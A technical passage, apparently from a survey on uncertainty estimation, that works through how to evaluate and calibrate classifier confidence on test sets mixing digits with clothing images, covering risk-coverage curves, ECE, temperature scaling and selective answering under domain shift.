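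Their first test reversed the usual roles of the datasets. They trained on Fashion-MNIST, then tested on a mix of clothing and MNIST digits, counting every answer on a digit as wrong. A deep ensemble classified slightly more of the clothing correctly than DUQ did, 93.6% against 92.4%. But DUQ was more accurate once the most uncertain images were removed, and it separated the two datasets better, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.861.

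On CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN, DUQ and the ensemble performed about equally. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that more complex images let ensemble members differ more. The graph also looks very different, because SVHN has about 26,000 test images and CIFAR-10 only 10,000. Even a perfect classifier would start at about 28% accuracy and have to reject 72% of the images to reach 100%. The difference in height between the two graphs is therefore mostly due to the sizes of the test sets.

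In both studies, a clear advantage over ordinary ensembles on small greyscale images disappeared on colour photographs. A method that does well on digits mixed with clothing therefore needs a separate test before anyone relies on it for photographs.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often summarise a risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) proposes AURC as the main measure of how well a confidence score catches errors, even when the test set contains new classes. AURC measures something different from how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar data. For example, in *MOOD*'s (2026) tests on predicting material properties, the detectors on average separated the two kinds of data hardly better than chance, yet abstaining on the samples they flagged still reduced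 the prediction error in most settings.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that a few confident mistakes influence AURC too much. Among the ten images, the trousers have the sixth-highest confidence, and the average risk over the ten possible coverage levels is 0.096. If the trousers had the highest confidence and the other images stayed in the same order, the average would be 0.324, more than three times as large.

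The proposed replacement divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images, including rejected ones. Moving the trousers to the top then raises the average only from 0.08 to 0.13. This measure is a better summary for someone who wants to know how many errors will be accepted overall. AURC's sensitivity to the top of the ranking is less of a fault for someone who will act only on the most confident answers.

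Either area can hide the difference that matters to a particular user. *ShiftGuard* (2026) ranked a classifier's answers on 10,000 test images, of which 708 were wrong. The 5,000 most trusted answers included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by a score that combined three signals. Among the 9,000 most trusted, the counts were almost equal, at 281 and 286. Reporting the errors at one or two realistic coverage levels is therefore more useful than reporting an area alone.

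### Recent tests on mixed data

*TASTE* (2026), the most closely related recent experiment, mixed MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in sets of 10,000 images, raising the share of clothing from 0 to 20% in steps of two percentage points. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, as the sweep formula predicts. *TASTE* also scored how poorly each image fit the training data and set a cut-off that 95% of held-out digits passed. This cut-off caught most of the clothing at every share, and setting it used no clothing images.

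Some scores do very badly on mixtures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested language classifiers on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar text. Rejecting the texts with the worst energy scores hardly reduced the risk on any of its four dataset pairs. On one pair, at 80% coverage, a different score removed 34% of the unfamiliar texts, while a classifier trained on artificial examples to recognize unfamiliar text as an extra class removed 60%.

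The results also depend on how much the unfamiliar data differs from the training data. In *MARVEL* (2026), a study of medical images, risk on one dataset stayed near zero up to a coverage of about 50% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data. When they came from held-out classes of the same dataset, risk began to rise at about 30%. Clothing is very different from digits, so its threshold curve is probably close to the first case.

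### Which graph to use

The sweep curve is useful for questions about averages, such as what share of clothing images would trigger an alarm based on mean confidence. It can't show how safe it is to act on the classifier's answer for a particular image.

The threshold curve, drawn at a stated share of clothing images and with coverage plotted below it, shows how often someone who acts only on answers above 0.9 would be right and how many images they would have to check by hand. It is also the better graph for Schut and colleagues' purpose. Their search for an explanation stops at a probability of 0.99, so the number of clothing images above that level matters more to them than the average confidence over all clothing images.

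The risk–coverage curve is a fairer way to compare how well two networks' confidence scores rank mistakes below correct answers, because it doesn't depend on how high each network's scores are overall.

A user who needs a cut-off still has to choose it in advance, usually on familiar data, and it may then fail if the share of unfamiliar images changes. *ShiftGuard* used 1,000 images to choose a cut-off that aimed for at most 5% errors. With entropy as the score, it accepted 8,482 of the 10,000 test images and got 174 of those wrong, an error rate of 2.05%. If it had also accepted 300 unfamiliar images, the same classifier and cut-off would have produced 474 errors out of 8,782, or 5.4%, which is above the target.

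## Judging calibration when some images have no right answer

A calibrated classifier is right as often as its confidence implies. A digit network's answer for a shoe is always wrong, so its confidence on shoes would have to be zero to match its success rate. But a ten-class softmax cannot give a confidence below 0.1.

Researchers often settle for a weaker ideal, in which the network gives all ten digits the same probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the true probabilities for their letters are unavailable, and say only that they expect predictions to be closer to uniform on letters than on digits. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for a shoe is as unsure as its outputs allow, but its confidence is still 0.1 too high because no digit is correct.

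### The smallest possible gap

Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence in the sweep formulas gives the confidence gap on a mixture:

gap = (1 − π) × (c_D − a) + π × c_F

The first term is the digits' contribution to the gap, and the second is the clothing's. Accuracy on clothing is zero, so all of the network's confidence there counts towards the second term. If the network is calibrated on digits, c_D equals a and the gap is π × c_F. Since c_F is at least 0.1, the gap is at least 0.1π. When half the images are clothing, the gap is at least 0.05, whatever the training method.

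Most networks have gaps well above this minimum. When half the images are clothing, the gap is 0.325 for Hein and colleagues' ordinary LeNet and 0.116 for their ACET network. Tang and colleagues' OTIS network, whose mean confidence and accuracy on digits are both 0.990, has a gap of 0.10, twice the minimum.

A network can have a gap of zero on a mix of digits and clothing even though it is miscalibrated on both. The diagonal Laplace version of LeNet had a mean confidence of 0.845 on digits and 0.425 on clothing. If it classifies 99% of digits correctly, its gap disappears when about 25% of the images are clothing, because its underconfidence on digits cancels its overconfidence on clothing.

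### Why any clothing breaks calibration

The stronger result comes from looking at one confidence level at a time. Take a network that is calibrated on digits, and suppose that m digits and n clothing images have confidence p. The network is right on p × m of the digits and on none of the clothing, so its accuracy at that level is

p × m / (m + n)

To be calibrated on the mixture, the network must be right on a fraction p of the images to which it gives confidence p. A network calibrated on digits already meets this requirement on the digits alone. At any confidence level above zero, clothing images count as wrong and lower the accuracy below p, or make it zero if the level contains no digits. All the clothing would therefore need a confidence of exactly zero. Softmax never gives that, so a ten-class network that is calibrated on digits cannot be calibrated on any mixture that includes clothing.

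The proof also gives the size of the error. At level p, the network is overconfident by

p × n / (m + n)

which is its confidence multiplied by clothing's share of the images at that level. If 970 digits and 10 clothing images have a confidence of 0.99, the error is only 0.01. If 5 digits and 500 clothing images have a confidence of 0.5, it is 0.495. A network can therefore stay nearly calibrated at the high confidences people act on, provided that little clothing reaches them.

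A ten-class network can be calibrated on a mixture of digits and clothing if its underconfidence on digits offsets its overconfidence on clothing. This is impossible when more than 90% of the images are clothing, because accuracy is then below 0.1, and the highest of ten class probabilities is always at least 0.1.

### Letting the network answer "not a digit"

Adding an eleventh output for images that are not digits removes these limits. The right answer for a shoe is then "not a digit", and the probabilities of the ten digits no longer have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero.

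A separate detector can serve the same purpose by estimating q, the probability that the image is a digit. The program multiplies each digit's probability by q and assigns 1 − q to "not a digit". In the earlier ten-image example, the network gave the trousers a 0.91 probability of being a 1. If the detector estimates a q of 0.2 for the trousers, the probability of a 1 drops to 0.182 and the probability of "not a digit" is 0.8.

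The experimenter can score this result in two ways. If the network has to name a digit, its prediction for the trousers is an error with a confidence of 0.182. This confidence approaches zero as q does, so the minimum of 0.1 no longer applies. If "not a digit" counts as an answer, the prediction is correct with a confidence of 0.8. Accuracy on clothing is then the fraction of clothing images the network rejects, and the sweep formula for accuracy needs an extra term, π times that fraction. Any digits the network rejects count as errors.

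An extra answer makes calibration possible, but q still has to be accurate, and its correct value can depend on the share of clothing images. Suppose that half the test images are clothing and that, among images with a certain smudged shape, four in five are digits. The odds of a digit are 4 to 1, so q should be 0.8. If the share of clothing rises to 90%, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and q should be about 0.31. A detector that perfectly separates digits from clothing avoids this problem because its q is 1 for every digit and 0 for every clothing image at any share.

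Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, fit an output for an extra class without using any unfamiliar images. They score how unfamiliar each held-out familiar image looks, and relabel the 5% with the highest scores as the extra class. They then fit a curve that converts the unfamiliarity score into a raw score for that class, and apply the softmax to all the raw scores together. They compare this with the usual hard rule, which rejects an image with total confidence if its unfamiliarity score is above a cut-off.

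Their classifier was trained on ImageNet, and one of their scores was based on its largest raw score. With that score, the extra soft output reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar images, but most of the miscalibration remained. ECE fell from 22.6% to 17.3% on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and from 29.8% to 25.7% on pictures of textures. On familiar test images, ECE fell from 6.2% to 5.6%, while the classification error rose slightly, from 25.2% to 25.4%.

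### Recalibrating on a mixture

An experimenter could instead keep the ten outputs and adjust the confidences to suit the mixture. Suppose the network gives 100 digits a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 of them right. Adding 100 clothing images with the same confidence leaves 70 correct answers out of 200, so accuracy drops to 35%. Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.35 makes it match the accuracy again.

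The fix lasts only as long as the mixture stays the same. In this table, a positive error means that confidence is too high.

| Clothing images added to the 100 digits | Accuracy | Error with confidence 0.7 | Error with confidence 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | −0.35 |
| 50 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 35% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 300 | 17.5% | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| 900 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Without the clothing images, the reset confidence is half what it should be, and someone who checks every answer below 0.5 would needlessly check all 100 digits. With 900 clothing images, the correct confidence would be 0.07, which a ten-class softmax cannot give because its highest probability is always at least 0.1.

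The usual recalibration method, *temperature scaling*, is less flexible than the correction in this example because it divides all the raw scores by a single temperature, T. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.1, and a temperature below 1 moves it towards 1. With T = 2, a top score's lead over each of the other nine shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.33, which is close to the correction in the example. But the same temperature also halves a lead of 7, so confidence on a clearly written digit falls from 0.99 to 0.79.

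The experimenter chooses the temperature T by minimising the log loss (the usual training loss) on held-out labelled images. This works well when the test images resemble the held-out ones. When Guo and colleagues did this for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Fitting a temperature on MNIST can go wrong because digit networks make so few mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that log loss has a single best temperature T if the network misclassifies at least one of the held-out images. If it classifies them all correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence approaches 1. For a network with an error rate of 0.51%, a random sample of 100 digits has a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, but a sample of thousands is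 very unlikely to contain none. Mattei and Loureiro also suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

A temperature fitted on familiar images improves calibration much less on unfamiliar ones. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) trained networks on six of a dataset's ten classes and tested them on all ten, treating low confidence as the answer "unknown". They also ran an ordinary test with no unknown classes. The table shows the ECE of one type of network, ResNet.

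| Dataset and test | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no unknown classes | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, four unknown classes | 0.346 | 0.230 |
| House numbers (SVHN), no unknown classes | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| House numbers (SVHN), four unknown classes | 0.220 | 0.204 |

The house-number network was already well calibrated on familiar images, so temperature scaling corrected little, and most of the error on the mixed test remained. The same is probably true of an MNIST network. Temperature scaling can even make overconfidence on clothing worse, as it did for the LeNet whose mean confidence on clothing rose from 0.663 to 0.752. That network was slightly underconfident on digits, and the temperature that corrected this also raised its confidence on clothing.

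### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Another option is to include some unfamiliar images when choosing the temperature. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying animals, chest X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides. They combined five training methods with ten ways of recalibrating, and evaluated the models on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as scans from a different machine or hospital.

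For some recalibration methods, the researchers added about one photograph of a texture to the calibration set for every ten ordinary images. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks, and their labels gave every class the same probability. The best temperature therefore had to balance confident predictions on the ordinary images against uniform ones on the textures.

Suppose, in a simplified example, that the top score leads the others by 7 on every digit, and the network's confidence and accuracy are both 0.992. The best temperature is then 1. Adding one texture for every ten digits, with a lead of 3 on each texture, raises the best temperature to about 1.22. Confidence on textures falls from 0.69 to 0.57, which makes the network less overconfident on them. But confidence on digits also falls, to 0.972, while accuracy stays at 0.992, so the network is now underconfident on digits.

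Roschewitz and colleagues found much the same trade-off. For single models, recalibrating with textures gave the best calibration on shifted images across all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, and the recalibration methods did not differ significantly when they all used textures. But on five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on ordinary ones.

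Training can have a similar effect without extra images. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class, with a penalty on overly concentrated probabilities. Without recalibration, the combination gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks, and in two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training. On MNIST, their smoothing setting would lower the target for the correct digit from 1 to 0.955. A network that matched this target while classifying 99.5% of digits correctly would be underconfident by 0.04.

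Their advice for ensembles is different. They averaged groups of three models and found that adding textures often made calibration worse, on both shifted and ordinary images. For shifted images, applying temperature scaling to each member without textures, before averaging, worked best. Scaling the averaged predictions instead gave better calibration on ordinary images in five tasks.

A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence. Suppose three networks each classify 90% of digits correctly, always with a confidence of 0.9, so each is calibrated, and no two misclassify the same digit. On 70% of the digits, all three are right and the ensemble's confidence is 0.9. On the other 30%, two are right and one is wrong, so the ensemble still picks the correct digit, but with a confidence of about 0.6. The ensemble is therefore always right, but its mean confidence is 0.81. Raising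 the members' temperatures would make it even more underconfident.

These results apply only indirectly to digits mixed with clothing. The shifted images in the study all belonged to known classes, so each had a right answer, and the textures appeared only in the calibration set. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) is closer to the mixing test. It trains classifiers on both familiar and unrelated images, and reports better calibration when some of the test data is out-of-distribution. An experimenter who tries either approach on a digit network should use textures or noise as the unrelated images, rather than clothing.

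### How ECE changes with the share

ECE is never smaller than the absolute confidence gap. Both add up the same weighted differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin, but ECE drops the signs first, so the differences cannot cancel. The two are equal unless some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident.

The ten-image example from the first section shows how they diverge. The table reweights the example's seven digits and three clothing images to different shares, using bins 0.2 wide.

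| Share of clothing | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 6.6% | −0.068 | 0.114 |
| 15.4% | 0 | 0.164 |
| 30% | 0.112 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 0.266 | 0.363 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

ECE falls slightly as the first clothing images are added, because the trousers cancel some of the network's underconfidence in the top bin. A small drop in ECE therefore doesn't show that the network handles clothing well. At a clothing share of 15.4%, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is zero, but ECE is 0.164 because overconfidence and underconfidence fall in different bins and don't cancel. With only clothing, accuracy is zero in every bin, so both measures equal the mean confidence on clothing, however the bins are chosen.

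Each bin's signed error changes linearly as the share of clothing images rises. Its absolute value can bend only where the error crosses zero, so ECE plotted against the share is a series of straight segments. Unlike the sweep curve, ECE can change direction even though the network and scoring rule stay the same.

For a network that is calibrated on digits, every bin with clothing in it is overconfident and no bin is underconfident. ECE then equals the gap, π × c_F, at every share. Most well-trained digit networks come close to this. In general, ECE on a mixture lies between two limits:

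|gap| ≤ ECE ≤ (1 − π) × ECE on digits + π × c_F

When half the images are clothing, the ECE of Hein and colleagues' ordinary LeNet is at least 0.325. If its ECE on digits alone were 0.005, its ECE on the mixture would be at most 0.330, so calculating it would add almost no information beyond the gap. ECE on digits alone is more informative because it can reveal underconfidence that the clothing images would hide.

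### Log loss and the Brier score need a label for clothing

ECE can be calculated from the network's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right, but log loss and the Brier score also depend on which class is correct. Log loss uses the probability the network gave to the correct class. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the network's probabilities and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An image of a shoe has no correct digit, so neither score is defined for it until the experimenter chooses a target.

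Clothing images have no correct digit, so their target probabilities have to be chosen. One option is a target of 0 for all ten digits. Another is 0.1 for each digit, as in the calibration sets with textures. A third is to add an eleventh class with a target of 1. The table shows each option applied to two sets of probabilities for a handbag. In the first set, the network gives 0.91 to one digit and 0.01 to each of the others. In the second, it gives 0.1 to every digit. The network has no output for the eleventh class, so that class has a probability of 0 in both sets.

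| Target for clothing | Brier score, confident network | Brier score, uniform network | Log loss, confident network | Log loss, uniform network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every digit | 0.829 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 for every digit | 0.729 | 0 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| 1 for an eleventh class | 1.829 | 1.1 | infinite | infinite |

The two Brier scores differ by 0.729 in every row. For networks with ten outputs, changing the target only adds a constant, so it cannot change which network scores better, but it can make two published scores impossible to compare. The definition used by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also divides the sum by the number of classes, which makes their scores for digits a tenth the size of those in the table.

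Log loss depends much more on the target. With a target of zero for every digit, clothing images add nothing to the loss. With an eleventh class, a single clothing image makes the loss infinite for any ordinary digit network. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that the hard reject rule has the same problem, because it gives some outcomes a probability of exactly zero. Rejecting a single familiar image makes its loss infinite, and they set the cut-off to reject about 5% of familiar images. Of the three targets, only 0.1 for every digit makes log loss useful on clothing for ten-class networks.

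With that target, a network that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1 gets the best possible Brier score on clothing images, but its ECE on them is still 0.1.

Lyu and colleagues tried to work around the lack of an "unknown" output by calculating its probability from the class probabilities. They subtract each class probability from 1 and multiply the results. If a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, the probability of "unknown" is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The digit probabilities already add up to 1, so the new total is 1.35. Because this is not a proper set of probabilities, a Brier score based on it is hard to interpret.

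### When a higher sweep curve means better calibration

The natural reference for the sweep curve is the diagonal line where accuracy equals mean confidence. The network is underconfident on average at points above this line and overconfident at points below it, where the vertical distance to the line is the confidence gap.

Schut and colleagues' rule that a higher line on their graph is better holds only below the diagonal, where a higher line means less overconfidence. Above the diagonal, it means more underconfidence.

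The versions of LeNet from the earlier comparison fall on both sides of the diagonal. Assuming each classifies 99% of digits correctly, their accuracies at a mean confidence of 0.8 are as follows.

| Version | Accuracy | Position relative to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 0.39 below |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 75% | 0.05 below |
| Diagonal Laplace | 88% | 0.08 above |

Diagonal Laplace has the highest line at this point, but the Kronecker-factored version is closer to the diagonal. Being close to the diagonal doesn't prove calibration either, because the line for diagonal Laplace crosses the diagonal at a mean confidence of about 0.74, where 25% of the images are clothing and the errors on digits and clothing cancel.

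No ten-class network can stay on the diagonal at every share of clothing. When the test set is all clothing, accuracy is zero and mean confidence is at least 0.1, so every line ends below the diagonal. A line that starts above the diagonal must then cross it at some share, however badly calibrated the network is on digits and clothing separately.

The ensembles' lines in the graph by Schut and colleagues could be higher partly because the ensembles are underconfident on digits, as the example of three averaged networks shows they can be. Drawing the diagonal on the graph and reporting mean confidence and accuracy on digits alone would show whether they are.

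## Deciding which shares to report

An experimenter can choose what share of a test set is clothing. Xia and Bouganis point out that people using a classifier can decide how serious each kind of mistake is, but can't control the share of unfamiliar images and probably know little about it. Testing at a single share, even 50%, therefore means guessing what share users will encounter.

It is safer to report results for digits alone, clothing alone, and several shares in between, including small ones. If the preferred network changes at some share, the experimenter should report that share too. For a network that stays fixed, reweighting the saved outputs gives the result at every share without further runs.

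### What the two ends leave out

Accuracy, mean confidence and the confidence gap all change linearly with the share, so readers can calculate them for any share in between from the values at the lowest and highest shares. Linearity also makes it easy to account for uncertainty about the share. If the share is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the expected gap is the gap at 10%.

A reader can calculate accuracy above a fixed cut-off for any share of clothing images if the experimenter reports the fractions in the threshold formula, even though this accuracy does not change linearly with the share. The highest coverage a network can reach at a given risk depends on a cut-off that changes with the share, so the experimenter has to calculate it from the full set of confidences and report it for each share.

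Rankings can also change between the smallest and largest shares of clothing images. This table gives the confidence gap for three versions of LeNet from the earlier comparison, again assuming that each classifies 99% of digits correctly. A negative gap means the classifier is underconfident.

| Share of clothing | Ordinary | Kronecker-factored Laplace | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | −0.061 | −0.145 |
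| 1% | 0.009 | −0.056 | −0.139 |
| 5% | 0.035 | −0.038 | −0.117 |
| 10% | 0.068 | −0.015 | −0.088 |
| 25% | 0.167 | 0.054 | −0.003 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.169 | 0.140 |
| 100% | 0.663 | 0.399 | 0.425 |

The ordinary network has the smallest absolute gap up to a clothing share of about 5%. The Kronecker-factored version has the smallest from there to 20%, the diagonal version from 20% to 76%, and the Kronecker-factored version again above 76%. An experimenter who tested only at 25% would choose the diagonal version because its errors on digits and clothing happen to cancel at that share.

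The table should include several small shares because an accurate network makes few mistakes on digits, so even a little clothing can account for much of its accepted errors. The invented network in the earlier threshold example accepted 10% of clothing at a cut-off of 0.9, but accepted and misread only 0.2% of digits. Clothing accounts for half of that network's accepted errors once it makes up 2% of the images. The seven shares in the table would be a reasonable default for the digit test.

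### An advantage that appears only in mixtures

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model, BERT, on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, such as NewsQA or TriviaQA. The model could decline to answer when its confidence was low.

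They wrote the mixture as

p_test = α × p_source + (1 − α) × q_unknown

where p_source is the familiar data and q_unknown the unfamiliar data. Their α is the familiar fraction, so it equals 1 − π, and an α of 0.9 means that 10% of the questions are unfamiliar. Anyone comparing their graphs with a plot against π has to reverse one of the axes.

The simplest measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its answer. The alternative was a *calibrator*, a small second model that uses the five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage to predict whether an answer is right. The researchers trained it on held-out SQuAD questions and on questions from another of the five datasets, so its training data did not include the kind of unfamiliar question used in the test.

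At equal shares, averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets, the model could answer 56.1% of the questions with 80% accuracy when it used the calibrator, and 48.2% when it used raw probabilities. Kamath and colleagues also varied the share, measuring the calibrator's advantage by the area under the risk–coverage curve. The advantage nearly disappeared when all the questions came from SQuAD and when none did.

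The raw probabilities explain this pattern. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. Within either source, answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, so ranking by probability worked. But in a mixture, a SQuAD answer at 0.6 ranked below a much less reliable unfamiliar one at 0.65. The calibrator could correct some of this because passage length helps tell the sources apart. Without passage length, its coverage dropped from 56.1% to 51.7%.

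Reporting only the lowest and highest shares would have missed almost all of the calibrator's benefit. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers changed the share of clothing images in the calibrator's training data along with the share in the test, so each point on their graph comes from a differently trained calibrator. A calibrator trained on one share could give worse results when used on another.

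The unfamiliar questions also had correct answers, unlike clothing in a digit test. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the questions in the other datasets, with an average of 39%. If b is the accuracy on unfamiliar data, the accuracy formula gains a term:

accuracy = (1 − π) × a + π × b

At equal shares this gives 59.9%. A perfect ranking would put all the correct answers first, so coverage at 80% accuracy could reach 0.599 / 0.8, or 75%, which matches the upper limit Kamath and colleagues report. If the unfamiliar questions had no right answers, b would be zero and the limit would be 51%, which is less than the calibrator achieved. A digit network should decline every garment, but declining every unfamiliar question here would have thrown away many correct answers.

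Kamath and colleagues also tried to use low confidence to detect questions that the passage does not answer. The calibrator scored 54.0% and raw probability 53.1%, hardly better than the 48.9% from always giving the more common response. Those questions closely resemble answerable ones, so detecting them is harder than telling images of clothing from digits.

### Calculating where two scores cross

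In the tests by Xia and Bouganis, described earlier, energy became a better score than ordinary confidence for some kinds of image as the unfamiliar share grew. They use the same mixture formula, with α again the familiar fraction, and plot results over a range of α values. A reader can use their separate results for familiar and unfamiliar images to calculate the share at which one score overtakes another.

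Suppose the classifier misclassifies a fraction e of familiar images. The images it ought to reject are then its mistakes on familiar images, which make up (1 − π) × e of the mixture, and all the unfamiliar images, which make up π. The AUROC for separating these from correct answers is an average of two AUROCs, weighted by those amounts. A second score overtakes the first when its gain on unfamiliar images makes up for its loss on familiar mistakes:

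π / (1 − π) = e × loss on familiar mistakes / gain on unfamiliar images

One of their networks misclassified 19.0% of familiar photographs. For that network, the table shows how many percentage points of AUROC entropy and energy gain or lose relative to ordinary confidence.

| Score | Unfamiliar images | Loss on familiar mistakes | Gain on unfamiliar images | Share at which it overtakes confidence |
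|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | average of nine datasets | 0.34 | 0.81 | 7% |
| Energy | average of nine datasets | 8.36 | 1.06 | 60% |
| Energy | textures | 8.36 | 2.49 | 39% |
| Energy | wildlife photographs | 8.36 | −0.10 | never |

A test at only a 50% share would show entropy ahead of confidence and energy behind it on average, but not the shares at which entropy and energy each cross confidence. The crossing for energy also depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image, so a report should name the dataset whenever it gives a crossing.

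The error rate e matters as much as the scores. If a digit network had the same losses and gains but an error rate of 1%, energy would overtake confidence at a 7% share of clothing images instead of 60%, and entropy would overtake it below 1%. With an accurate classifier, the best score can therefore change at shares below 25%, which a test at 25%, 50% and 75% doesn't cover.

These crossings are less certain than the AUROCs used to calculate them because the formula divides by a small difference. If energy's average gain were 0.5 points instead of 1.06, the crossing would move from 60% to 76%. The experimenter should calculate the crossing for each training run and report the range.

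The preferred score also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. Xia and Bouganis assign a penalty of β to an accepted mistake on a familiar image and 1 − β to an accepted unfamiliar image. Lowering β increases the penalty for accepting unfamiliar images, and they found that it favoured the same methods as raising the unfamiliar share. A report that gives a crossing should therefore also state the penalties it assumes.

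They also designed a score, SIRC, whose performance depends less on the share. One version starts from entropy and lowers the score further when the network's internal features look unusual. Its average AUROC on unfamiliar images was 93.4%, compared with 91.0% for ordinary confidence, and it was less than 0.2 points worse than entropy at finding familiar mistakes. It fell behind ordinary confidence only when familiar mistakes accounted for most of the penalty. For a user who doesn't know the share, this steadiness may matter more than the best result at any one share.

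### A stronger model that loses its lead

The share can also change which model is better. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) found this in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, where they tested models that answer questions about pictures. The familiar questions came from VQA v2, a standard dataset, and the unfamiliar ones from AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make such models fail. They used the same mixture formula to build test sets in which 10%, 33.3%, 50% and 66.7% of the questions were unfamiliar. Each set contained 5,000 AdVQA questions.

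They compared raw probabilities with a selector, which works much like the calibrator of Kamath and colleagues. Their training method, *Learning from Your Peers* (LYP), splits the training data into ten parts and trains ten models, each with a different part left out. Each model answers the questions in the part it did not train on, and the selector learns from whether those answers were right. The older approach withholds some data from the main model and trains the selector on that data.

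The table shows the highest percentage of questions each system could answer with an error rate of at most 5%. OFA-Large is a bigger and more accurate version of OFA-Base.

| Share of unfamiliar questions | OFA-Large, raw probability | OFA-Base, LYP selector | OFA-Large, LYP selector | OFA-Large, selector trained on withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| 10% | 43.7 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
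| 33.3% | 21.0 | 27.9 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 66.7% | 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

On familiar questions alone, the larger model with raw probabilities beats the smaller model with a selector. They are about level when 10% of the questions are unfamiliar, and the smaller model is far ahead from 33.3%. A straight line between the first two rows puts the point where they perform equally at about 8.5%. This estimate is rough because the smaller model's figures come from a single run.

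The two selectors for OFA-Large also swap ranks, at a share somewhere between 10% and 33.3%. They differ by at most 1.6 points, so the swap is a weak reason to prefer either.

All these figures are slightly better than a user could expect, because Dancette and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best cut-off for each mixture, while a user has to choose one in advance. When the researchers chose the cut-off on familiar validation questions, aiming for 5% errors, OFA-Large with its LYP selector made 4.99% errors on familiar test questions. With 10% unfamiliar questions, the error rate rose to 6.29%.

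When the cut-off is fixed in advance, even the order of the best models changes. One of the scores gives up to 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −100 for a wrong answer, so a system that never answers gets 0. The next table shows this score per 100 questions for two models with LYP selectors, CLIP-ViL and OFA-Large. CLIP-ViL gets 70.7% of familiar questions right, and OFA-Large gets 77.8%.

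| Share of unfamiliar questions | OFA-Large | CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 33.3% | −12.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | −29.5 | 0.0 |
| 66.7% | −44.5 | −0.9 |

OFA-Large is clearly better than CLIP-ViL at shares up to 10%, but by 33.3% it scores lower than a system that refuses every question. CLIP-ViL answers fewer questions, and its score drops much less. The equivalent for a digit network is to choose the cut-off once, on held-out digits, and use it for every share in the report.

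### The share that sets off an alarm

Someone who monitors a classifier may care most about the smallest share of added images that can be detected from a change in confidence. Ackerman and colleagues measured this by shrinking CIFAR-10 photographs, converting them to grey and mixing them with handwritten digits. They raised an alarm if a statistical test found that the confidences in a window of new images differed significantly from the baseline. They trained ten versions of each classifier, leaving out a different digit each time.

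For all ten neural networks, a 1% share of clothing images was enough to trigger the alarm in at least half the simulations. Logistic regression, a simpler type of classifier, needed a share of 5% to 12%, averaging 8%. The neural networks were about 99% accurate on digits, and logistic regression was about 92% accurate. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a less accurate model's confidences are noisier, which makes a change harder to detect.

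Images of random pixels gave much less consistent results. The share needed for detection ranged from 1% to 21%, depending on which digit was missing from the neural network's training. The detection level from a single network is therefore a poor guide, even when the unfamiliar images stay the same.

A detection level is also hard to interpret without the number of images in the window. For Hein and colleagues' ordinary LeNet, 1% clothing lowers mean confidence by only 0.0034. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.06, the mean of 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.0006, so the drop is easy to detect. The mean of 100 images has a standard error of 0.006, which would hide the drop.

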